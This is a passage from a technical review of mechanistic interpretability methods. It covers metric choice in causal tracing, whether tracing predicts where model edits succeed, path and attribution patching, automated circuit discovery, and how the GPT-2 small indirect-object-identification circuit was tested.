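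Even the claim about the last subject token depended on the metric. Zhang and Nanda summed the MLP effects at that token over all layers and divided the result by the same sum for the middle subject tokens. With replacement, the ratio was 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the middle tokens had a larger total effect than the last one when measured by logit difference. The original study's emphasis on the last token is therefore partly a result of using probability as the metric.

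Probability can also miss components that suppress the correct answer, because it can't fall below zero. In the first IOI experiment with replacement, the correct name's probability was only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. A negative head had to lower it by about 0.027 to be detected. Head 11.10, which is known to suppress names, lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected, although this was most of the possible drop. With noise, the correct name's probability was 0.13, which gave negative heads more room to show an effect. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability was 0.0005, and neither negative head was detectable by probability, though both were detectable by logit difference.

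Dividing by a small probability creates the opposite problem. In an earlier study of arithmetic, Stolfo and others scored patches partly by the relative change in the correct answer's probability. This probability is usually tiny after replacement, so small absolute differences between layers become large relative ones. Zhang and Nanda reproduced the study's sharp peak and attributed its sharpness largely to this denominator.

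The logit difference avoids these problems, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends it in general because it cancels the effects of components that promote both answers. This cancellation is a drawback for someone who wants to know why the model outputs a name at all, because a head that raises the logits of all names doesn't show up in the score.

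The wrong answer used in the metric needs to be chosen as carefully as the corrupted prompt. If the corrupted prompt replaces the subject with another, the wrong answer is the one that fits the second subject. Adding noise doesn't provide a wrong answer, so Zhang and Nanda used the one from the paired prompt. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses the false object from CounterFact, so for "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" it compares the logits of "Virginia" and "Milan". Any component that favours American states over Italian cities would raise the difference between these logits, even if it didn't help identify the state. Comparing "Virginia" with "Ohio" would largely cancel that component's effect and test more specifically whether the model identifies the right state.

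KL divergence doesn't require the researcher to specify a wrong answer, so it is useful when a task has many acceptable answers or the researcher cares about the whole output. However, the score also improves when patching restores parts of the output unrelated to the task, and it doesn't show which tokens changed. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names, KL divergence detected all three name movers but neither negative head.

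Two metrics can disagree about whether a component helps or hurts. On the task with years, when the prompt was corrupted with noise, head 6.1 appeared harmful by logit difference and helpful by probability. Reporting several metrics reveals such cases, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend that at least one of them be continuous and roughly linear in the logits.

### Restoring several layers at once

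Restoring single MLPs had so little effect that Meng and colleagues reported results for windows of ten layers. The window centred on layer 17, which spans layers 13 to 22, a fifth of the model, had the highest MLP effect. This shows that the ten layers together can restore much of the answer, but not that layer 17 is special or that any layer in the window could do it alone.

Restoring a window of layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. Zhang and Nanda compared the two, corrupting the prompt with noise and using probability as the metric, as in the original study. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak from restoring the layers together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peak of the summed effects. The single-layer results had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

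Some of the excess can come from the score, as it could for the neurons in the gender-bias study. Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, and the correct one starts 6 logits behind. Restoring any one of three layers adds 2 to the logit difference, which raises the correct token's probability from 0.25% to 1.8%. That is a gain of about 1.6 percentage points, and three such gains sum to less than 5. Restoring all three layers makes the logits equal and the probability 50%, a gain of nearly 50 points. Measured in logits, the joint effect equals the sum of the individual effects, because the layers don't interact in this example.

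The score can't explain the whole excess, because Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% with other combinations of score, corruption and window size too. They suggest two other reasons. When a single layer is restored to its clean output, the next layers still compute from partly corrupted inputs and may counteract the change, whereas patching a window replaces their outputs too. Several layers may also carry out one computation together, so that restoring only one has little effect, as with the AND gate in patching.

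The sum isn't a perfect baseline either, because the effect of patching one layer includes that layer's influence on later layers in the window, so adding the single-layer effects can count the same influence twice. Patching a window measures the layers' joint effect, and Zhang and Nanda advise doing it only if patching single layers shows little effect.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, it should also show where an edit will work best. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect with windows of five MLP layers, then used ROME to insert a false object at one layer at a time. They scored each edit by the fraction it achieved of the possible increase in the false object's probability.

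Many facts had their largest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit, but edits there succeeded anyway. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then tried to predict edit success statistically:

| Information used | Share of variation explained (R²) |
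|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 0.947 |
| Tracing effect | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.948 |

ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Much of the 0.947 therefore probably reflects ROME's failure at the last layer, and there was little variation for tracing to explain at the other layers.

The conclusion doesn't depend on this ceiling. Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT, two kinds of fine-tuning, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The relationship was strongest in a deliberately artificial task that copied causal tracing, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject. Even there, always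 editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

This contradicts the original study less than it first seems to. Meng and colleagues found that tracing effects and edit generalisation were both highest in the middle layers on average, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Meng and colleagues had also conjectured that any middle MLP could store any fact equally well. If so, one wouldn't expect a fact's own trace to predict the best layer for editing it. Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They still credit tracing with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than elsewhere.

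The finding more seriously weakens the argument that a successful edit confirms a location. If edits succeed almost anywhere, success at the traced layer is little evidence that the fact is stored there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* strengthens this objection with a method for finding the best possible edit at a chosen location. It gives an example where the evidence from editing looks strong but the localisation is clearly wrong.

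Examples in *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) suggest that an edit can override a fact without replacing it where it was stored. When GPT-2 XL processed "Elon Musk was born in", "South" (as in "South Africa") first became the top token in the logit lens at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to "Germany", "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. Another edit, which placed China in Antarctica, raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text 50-fold. Earlier work had linked such failures to edits whose subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. These examples come from a software demonstration and are too few to show how often either effect occurs.

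One reply to Hase and colleagues is that they tested the wrong kind of localisation. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes components that look up a fact from components that extract it and format it as an answer. It argues that methods that only measure effects on the output, including causal tracing, tend to pick out the second group. If this is right, causal tracing found a different stage in the models studied there from the one Meng and colleagues believed they had found in GPT-2 XL.

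Guo and colleagues edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they used probes to find the layers where the sport becomes readable from the activations, and fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the whole model and, separately, the same number of parameters in components chosen by causal tracing. Fine-tuning components chosen by their effect on the output often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model, which agrees with Hase and colleagues.

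Editing the lookup MLPs worked better on tests that go beyond the wording used for the edit. When the researchers changed a set of individual athletes' sports, only edits to these MLPs carried over meaningfully to multiple-choice questions. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the old answers after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. The advantage was slight when the edit had to make the model treat all athletes in one sport as golfers, and the retraining test was informative on only one of the tasks. Still, this is good evidence that a hypothesis about what each stage does can guide editing, at least when the edit is meant to last.

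Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, offer weaker support for tracing itself. They edited GPT-2 XL's judgments of statements such as "Soil absorbs oil" in layers suggested by tracing, and scored about 11 points of F1 above the best fine-tuning baseline on two datasets. But they used validation data to choose among several windows of layers and token positions, and a comparison with fine-tuning can't show that editing other layers would have worked less well. Tracing may help shorten the search for layers to edit, even if it can't replace that search.

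### The choices in order

1. Choose a task that the model does well. Gupta and colleagues found no tracing pattern before fine-tuning, when GPT-2 performed poorly, and clear patterns afterwards. The gap between the clean and corrupted scores also has to be large, because the normalised effect divides by it. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* drops facts with too small a gap, while *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) caps extreme values after normalising. Dropping them in advance is cleaner, provided that the report gives the rule and the number dropped.

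2. Decide which information to trace, and change the words that carry it. If several words do, corrupt them in separate experiments, because each can reveal different components.

3. Replace those words with others of the same kind and token length. This keeps the prompt realistic and supplies a natural wrong answer. If no suitable replacement exists, use noise, average over several draws, and check that it does enough damage to measure recovery.

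4. Score by logit difference, which can detect both helpful and harmful components, and choose a wrong answer that differs only in the respect under study. Also record the correct token's probability, to see whether the model would actually give the answer. Use KL divergence if the question concerns the whole output.

5. Restore single layers first. If their effects are too small, use a window, state its width, and attribute the result to the whole window.

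6. Repeat the experiment with other wordings before naming a layer. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layers 16, 12 and 20 of GPT-2 XL with three phrasings of the same fact.

7. If the aim is to edit the model, compare edits at several layers directly, and include rephrased questions and unrelated facts in the test. A tracing peak doesn't reliably predict which layer will do best.

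## Tracing paths and approximating patches with gradients

Activation patching can show that a component matters without showing which later components it works through. When a researcher patches a head in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the new output can affect every later head and MLP. Suppose the logit difference falls by 3. The head may have directly raised the logit of the correct name, it may have supplied information that helps determine where a head in layer 9 attends, or both. The measured drop is the total effect over all these routes. To turn a list of important heads into a circuit, researchers have to measure the routes separately.

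### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching for this. It changes a head's output only for chosen later components, while the rest of the network goes on receiving the original output. A path patch needs two prompts, a sender and one or more receivers. The sender is a head. A receiver is the query, key or value of a later head, or the final row of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. For IOI, the original prompt is an ordinary IOI sentence and the new prompt is the same sentence with three unrelated names, so this is a form of noising. The procedure takes four forward passes:

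1. Run the model on the new prompt and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and store its activations.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the new prompt, and hold every other head at its original output. Recompute the MLPs and layer normalisations, and record the value that the receiver would now take.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver, which gets the recorded value. Recompute everything after it and measure the logit difference.

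Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. In step 4 the sender has its original output again, so the change can reach the logits only through the receiver.

The MLPs aren't frozen in step 3, so a "direct" path can include routes through MLPs. Freezing them too would measure a narrower effect. These routes are one reason path patching from a head to the logits can disagree with logit attribution, which leaves out any effect through later MLPs. Path patching also compares the head's output with its output on another prompt, whereas logit attribution compares it with zero. Because the later heads are frozen in path patching, backup heads can't hide the effect by compensating for it.

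### From a head to another head's query

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and found the three name movers. They then asked what makes these heads attend to the correct name. The heads' values seemed only to copy names. Their keys were unlikely to explain the attention, because the correct name comes early in the sentence and its row can't contain information about later words, such as the repeated name. The remaining candidate was the queries at END.

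To test head 7.9 as the sender, the researcher replaces its output on the sentence about Mary and John with its output on "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Laura gave a drink to", keeps all other heads as they were, and records the queries that the three name movers would now compute. In the last run, the name movers use those queries to attend, then write to the output. Wang and colleagues did this for each earlier head, averaging over more than 200 pairs of prompts, and found that patching any of four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) significantly lowered the logit difference. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended less to the correct name and more to the first occurrence of the subject. These four are the S-inhibition heads, and repeating the step with their values as the receivers led back to the heads that detect the repeated subject.

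This shows that the connection matters, but not what information passes along it. To find out, the researchers made sentences that altered either the subject's name or its position, and patched the outputs of the S-inhibition heads from these sentences. The resulting logit difference was close to

2.31·P + 0.99·T

where P is 1 if the heads carry the original information about position and −1 if it is inverted, and T is 1, 0 or −1 if the information about the name is original, unrelated or inverted. The heads therefore mainly pass on where the repeated name first occurred, and to a lesser extent which name it was.

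Path patching takes a lot of compute when there are no known heads to start from. GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible connections between heads, counting queries, keys and values separately. Steps 3 and 4 take two passes per connection, so testing them all would take about 57,000 passes for each pair of prompts. One connection can also belong to many longer paths, and there are far more whole paths from the embeddings to the logits than there are connections. A method called *Isolating Path Effects* scores these whole paths. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to Brunello and others. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) credits Goldowsky-Dill and others with extending path patching to any number of paths at once.

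### Attribution patching

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* replaces the separate runs with a calculation. Let m(a) be the score as a function of one activation a in the corrupted run, with the prompt held fixed. Patching in the clean value changes the score by m(a_clean) − m(a_corrupted). If the change in a is small, m is close to a straight line over that range, so

effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · g

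where g is the gradient of m at a_corrupted, the list of rates at which the score changes with each number in the activation. If the activation has two numbers, patching changes them by 0.5 and −1, and the gradient is (2, 0.3), the estimated effect is 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7.

Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute gradients in training, gives g for every activation in the network in one backward pass. Two forward passes supply the clean and corrupted activations, and the rest is multiplication and addition. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the whole calculation takes about as much as four forward passes, compared with the 120,000 needed to patch GPT-2 XL's heads one by one.

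The estimates also add up within a layer, so an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. The same method works for a connection between two components, a sender and a receiver. The receiver's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so the estimate for the connection is the change in the sender's output multiplied by the gradient at the receiver's input. The same three passes are enough to estimate every connection in the model.

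### Where the straight line fails

Suppose the score depends on an activation through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends. Patching moves the activation from −6 to 6, which changes the score by 0.995. The slope at −6 is only about 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates the change as 12 × 0.0025, or 0.03. It would therefore miss a component that moves the score across almost its whole range. It can also overestimate the change. If patching moves the activation from 0, where the curve is steepest, to 6, the estimate is 1.5 but the true change is 0.498.

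Transformers contain several functions of this kind. For example, the softmax in an attention head is nearly flat when the head already puts almost all its attention on one token. The gradient with respect to the head's query can then be close to zero, even when fully patching the query would redirect the head's attention.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, *Attribution Patching* reports good agreement with real patches for head outputs, for the heads' queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for all MLPs but the first. Agreement was poor for the residual stream and the first MLP. Nanda attributes this to layer normalisation, which scales a change relative to the rest of the stream, so replacing a whole row is a large change and replacing one head's output is a small one. The first MLP also seems to act as an extension of the token embedding, and a straight line between the vectors for two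 words passes through points that correspond to no word.

Estimated and true effects can also agree poorly for connections. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the two in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and tended to be about twice as large.

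The method fails completely if the score is KL divergence from the model's normal output. This divergence is zero when nothing has been changed, and it can't be negative. The unmodified run is therefore at a minimum, where every gradient is zero, and so is every estimate. Syed and colleagues used scores such as the logit difference for this reason.

False negatives are worse than false positives here, because researchers can check high-scoring components with real patches but will probably never look at the others again. Both *Attribution Patching* and later work recommend using the estimates as a filter before activation patching.

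### Better approximations

One fix is to measure the slope at several points. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the line from the corrupted value to the clean one. For the sigmoid, averaging the slope at −4.8, −2.4, 0, 2.4 and 4.8 gives an estimate of 1.005, close to the true 0.995. Hanna and others introduced EAP-IG, which applies this idea to connections. One version moves the input embeddings from one prompt to the other in steps, typically five, and takes a gradient at each. This still takes little compute because each step covers all connections, but every activation moves at once, so the average may differ from the effect of patching one connection alone. A second version moves the activations directly, which multiplies the compute by the number of layers.

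Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduce AtP*, a variant of attribution patching that targets two causes of false negatives. The first is approximating the softmax by its slope, so for queries and keys they recompute it exactly. The second arises when a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, so that a small error in either can make the estimate vanish. To address this, they repeat the backward pass with the gradient through some layers switched off. They report that plain attribution patching already beats the other fast methods they tried, and that AtP* improves on it. They also give a way to bound the probability that important components remain undetected.

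Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series:

effect ≈ δ·g + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the activation, and H is the Hessian, which contains the rates at which the gradient changes. They argue that most of the error comes from the layers after the patched component. Correcting only for the curvature of a neuron's own activation function produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. When δ is large, the correction can overshoot or fall short, so they also split the change into five steps and correct each one. For the sigmoid, a single correction raises the estimate from 0.03 to only 0.21, but five steps give 0.99.

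The table shows their average errors on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 small, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
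| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |

The five-step correction works well on IOI in most models. On factual recall, where the corrupted prompt contains a random token, no method brought the error below about 32% in any model. Zhang and Wang say in the text that a single correction cuts the error for heads by 72% to 90%, but in their main table the cut ranges from 4% to 92%, and on Pythia-410M the error more than doubles. They did not compare their method with AtP*.

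A more basic objection is that each head needs its own second-order term, which takes at least one extra backward pass, while patching the head exactly takes one forward pass. By this count, the correction takes more compute than the measurement it approximates. Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score to select which heads to correct, but calculating it requires the same second-order term. For single heads, it seems simpler to run attribution patching on every head and then patch the leading candidates exactly.

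Attribution patching can also rank important heads too low. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 had the seventh-largest true effect on IOI but ranked 27th by attribution patching, which understated its effect more than fourfold. (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, whereas Wang and colleagues had identified it as a previous-token head.) Checking only the top 20 heads would have missed it, so the list of candidates should be long.

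### Automated circuit discovery

Choosing which connection to patch next, and deciding whether its effect is large enough to keep, is repetitive work. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), by Conmy and colleagues, automates it. The algorithm starts with the whole graph and works back from the output:

1. Take the next node, starting with the output, and pick one of the connections that enter it.
2. Replace what passes along that connection with its value from a corrupted prompt.
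3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's output and the output of the reduced graph.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the connection for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. Continue until every connection has had its turn.

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. The threshold limits the damage from each removal, not the total, so thousands of removals that each do little damage can add up to a large loss. ACDC also tests each removal with all earlier ones in place, so the order can matter. If either of two heads is enough for the behaviour, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first, and then has to keep the other.

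Conmy and colleagues first tested whether ACDC could recover circuits that people had already found by hand. On the task with years, it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections. All 68 were in the manual circuit, and they covered all five of that circuit's component types. But the results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and score. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used corrupted activations. On IOI, it did worse with logit difference as the score than with KL divergence.

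ACDC needs a forward pass for every connection it tests. Edge attribution patching, which Syed and colleagues proposed the same year, estimates the importance of every connection from three passes, ranks the connections by the absolute value of the estimates and keeps the top ones. Their paper compares the method with ACDC on three known circuits, using the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a connection from the known circuit ranks above one from outside it. Edge attribution patching scored higher on two tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence scored higher on the third. Results on the Python documentation task improved when they ran ACDC on the connections that edge attribution patching had kept.

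It is odd that a poor approximation to patching should beat a method built on patching. This may be partly because the methods were scored against circuits that people had worked out by hand. Those people may have missed some connections and included others that don't matter, so a method can score lower even when it is right. These comparisons also don't show how well the methods work on tasks whose circuits nobody has worked out by hand.

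### Results from the MIB benchmark

*MIB* mostly avoids this problem by scoring circuits on how closely they reproduce the model's own logit difference, averaged over circuits of many sizes. A score of 0 is perfect. For one model, which researchers trained to contain a known IOI circuit, the score is instead the area under the ROC curve, so higher is better. The table shows some of its results, followed by two entries from the November 2025 shared task.

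| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
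| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Average of four methods | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Filtering unstable connections | – | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

Over all tasks, *MIB* rates the input version of EAP-IG best. The activation version does at least as well in the columns above but clearly worse for Llama on school science questions. All the gradient methods do far better than random. Circuits made of whole heads and MLPs do poorly, probably because including a node means including all its outgoing connections. The main results don't include ACDC.

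Exact patching ranked first on GPT-2 small but did badly on Qwen, and on the known circuit it did worse than random. It used fewer examples because it takes long to run, which may explain some of this. But even exact patching measures each connection with all the others intact, while a circuit is what remains after thousands of connections are removed together. A more accurate estimate of single effects therefore doesn't guarantee a better circuit. This is also a reason not to judge corrections to attribution patching only by how well they match single patches.

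The circuit track of the shared task drew eight methods from three teams. Mondorf and others averaged the scores of three gradient methods and a fourth that learns which connections to prune. Nikankin and others dropped connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the training data, which also gives some indication of how stable these circuits are. Arad and colleagues write that all submissions matched or beat the strongest baselines, but their table has exceptions. Lower scores are better, and the filtering method scored 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, where plain edge attribution patching scored 0.09. The path-scoring method of Brunello and others scored 0.57 on IOI in Qwen, compared with 0.02 in GPT-2 small. The best baselines on IOI were already close to 0, so there was little room for improvement.

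### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic took a different approach to the errors of linear attribution. They built a stand-in for the model with most of the nonlinearity removed. To do this, they trained a replacement for the MLPs made of features, which are directions that are rarely active and often have a recognisable meaning. For each prompt, they held the attention patterns and normalisation scales at their values in the original model, and added an error term wherever the replacement's output differed from the original's. The input to each feature is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An attribution graph shows the largest of these contributions.

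The sums are exact for the replacement model on one prompt, but they are only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers test it by strengthening or suppressing features in the original and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Claude 3.5 Haiku has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph shows Texas features on the way to "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". This is much better evidence for an intermediate step than the graph alone, because the swap tests whether the model gives a specific wrong answer. However, the researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

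Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can't show why a head attended where it did. Researchers can answer that question with path patching to a query. Each feature also has its own activation function, so a large intervention can switch features on or off in ways that the contributions don't predict. Zhang and Wang identify this as a further source of curvature in attribution applied to features, but they don't measure its size.

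## Testing a whole circuit: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Path patching tests one connection at a time. Wang and colleagues used it to work backwards from the logits to a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI. But connections that each matter may not together account for the whole behaviour. The search could have missed heads that do the same job as one already found, or included heads that hardly matter once the others are present. The researchers therefore tested the whole circuit for faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

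### From the logits back to the repeated name

The proposed algorithm finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that appears twice and outputs the one that remains. The circuit has seven classes of heads. The researchers found most of them by path patching, then used a different experiment to check what the heads do.

| Class | Heads | Path or intervention that found them | Separate check |
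|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Head to logits (patching lowers the score) | Copy score above 95%, against under 20% for an average head |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Head to logits (patching raises the score) | Negative copy score of 98%, against 12% |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Head to the name movers' queries | Patches from sentences with altered names or positions |
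| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, and less clearly 0.10 | Head to the S-inhibition heads' values (0.10: keys) | Attention to repeats among random tokens |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, and less clearly 5.8, 5.9 | Head to the S-inhibition heads' values (5.8, 5.9: keys) | Prefix matching and copying on random tokens |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Head to the induction heads' keys | Attention to the previous token among random tokens |
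| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Head to logits, after knocking out the name movers | Attention patterns and outputs, which vary |

These classes add up to 26 heads, about 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position. (Wang and colleagues give 28 heads in the abstract that the ICLR conference lists for the published paper, but their tables of individual heads contain 26.)

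The copy score measures whether a head would copy names in general. The researchers take the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiply it by the head's value and output matrices as if the head attended only to that position, and convert the result into logits. The score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name is among the top five tokens. For the negative heads, they reverse the sign of the output first.

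A head could get a high copy score and never attend to a name, so Wang and colleagues measured attention separately. On IOI sentences, the name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. The more they attended to a name, the more they wrote in its direction, with a correlation above 0.81. The negative heads write in the opposite direction to the names they attend to, and Wang and colleagues speculate that this helps the model hedge, avoiding large losses when it is wrong.

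The S-inhibition heads attend from END mostly to S2, and mainly pass on where the repeated name first occurred. Patching in their outputs from sentences with longer openings, but the same distance between S1 and S2, left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.57 against 3.56). The heads therefore seem to pass on the position of S1 relative to S2.

To find where this information comes from, the researchers patched the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences with altered positions. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching from sentences with a different repeated name in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. These earlier heads evidently supply the position but hardly any information about the name, which the S-inhibition heads may read directly from the row at S2.

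The evidence is weakest for the earliest heads. On random tokens, heads 5.5 and 6.9 meet Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head. On IOI they instead signal where the subject first appeared. The random-token test doesn't cover this function, and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how the heads perform it. The test also did not detect head 0.10. On ordinary text, this head attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token when that token is a name, but the researchers know this only from looking at its attention patterns.

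### Three criteria

Let F(C) be the average logit difference when researchers knock out every head outside a circuit C. Wang and colleagues use mean ablation over three-name sentences for this. M is the full model, and C∖K is the circuit without a set of heads K. The criteria are:

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
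- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, some set K of other heads in the circuit makes |F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K∪{v}))| large.

Faithfulness is the special case of completeness in which K is empty. The other cases matter because a model can contain redundant components. Suppose a model has two separate circuits for a task, C₁ and C₂, and either alone is enough to produce a logit difference of 4. Without either, the difference is 0.

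A researcher who has found only C₁ will measure F(C₁) = 4, the same as the full model, so C₁ is perfectly faithful. If K is all of C₁, the circuit without K is empty and scores 0, while the model without K still has C₂ and scores 4. This gap of 4 is the incompleteness score for K, and it shows that C₁ is not the whole explanation.

The union of C₁ and C₂ is complete, but removing any single head from it changes nothing, because the other circuit takes over. The definition of minimality therefore allows researchers to remove a set K of other heads first. If K = C₂ and C₁ needs all its heads, then removing a head v from C₁ lowers the score from 4 to 0, so v belongs in the explanation. Without minimality, researchers could satisfy the first two criteria by calling the entire model the circuit.

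### How the IOI circuit scored

In the faithfulness test, which left every MLP intact, the 26-head circuit's logit difference fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of it. Knocking out all MLPs after the first lowers the full model's logit difference to −1.1, so the circuit depends on MLPs that the explanation doesn't cover.

Completeness is harder to measure because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, and found small incompleteness scores. They then used a greedy search to build up sets one head at a time, and found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. A high figure is bad here, because it means that with certain heads removed, the circuit and the model differ by almost as much as the whole effect the circuit should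 explain.

The worst sets mix heads from several classes, for example 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2, and the researchers could not say what the circuit was missing. The largest gap between circuit and model may be bigger than the search found. As printed in the appendix, each step of the search adds the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score, which may not be the head that most widens the gap.

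A circuit can be faithful without being complete. A simpler 13-head circuit, which omits the backup heads, the negative heads and the less clear members of the other classes, had a gap of only 0.1 from the full model, smaller than that of the 26-head circuit. But it was incomplete, because the model kept much more of its performance than the circuit did when random sets of heads or whole classes were removed from both. The small gap is probably due to omissions that cancel, since leaving out negative heads raises the logit difference and leaving out helpful ones lowers it. The greedy search found similarly large gaps for both circuits, so the 26-head circuit is better only on the easier tests of removing random sets or whole classes.

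Every head in the full circuit passed the minimality test, with an effect of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. This is a lenient standard. After the researchers had removed all the name movers and negative heads, removing either backup head 9.0 or 11.9 changed the score only from 0.45 to 0.41. The test also ignores the direction of the change, so if removing a head raises the score, that counts in favour of including it. This happened with name mover 9.6, whose removal after 9.9 and 10.0 raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

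The table of minimality results is also hard to reconcile with the headline figure. It gives the circuit a score of 2.62 before any removals, which is 74% of the model's 3.56, but a gap of 0.46 between the model and the circuit implies a circuit score of 3.10. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

### A prediction about new sentences

If GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the correct name should make it more likely to answer wrongly. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence that mentions the correct name again. For example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John then gives someone a bottle of milk. As a control, they used the same added sentences but repeated the subject's name, here John, instead.

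| Passage | Logit difference | Subject scores above the correct name |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI sentence | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the correct name | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control rules out the extra sentence as the cause. The result supports the second step of the algorithm but provides little evidence about which heads carry it out, because any account in which the model detects repetitions predicts the same errors. Wang and colleagues concede that, with enough effort, someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

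The prediction is also only roughly right. An algorithm that discards every repeated name would have no name left to choose, yet the model prefers the correct name about three-quarters of the time. On these passages, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to S2, which the original analysis doesn't cover.

### Checking an algorithm with matched swaps

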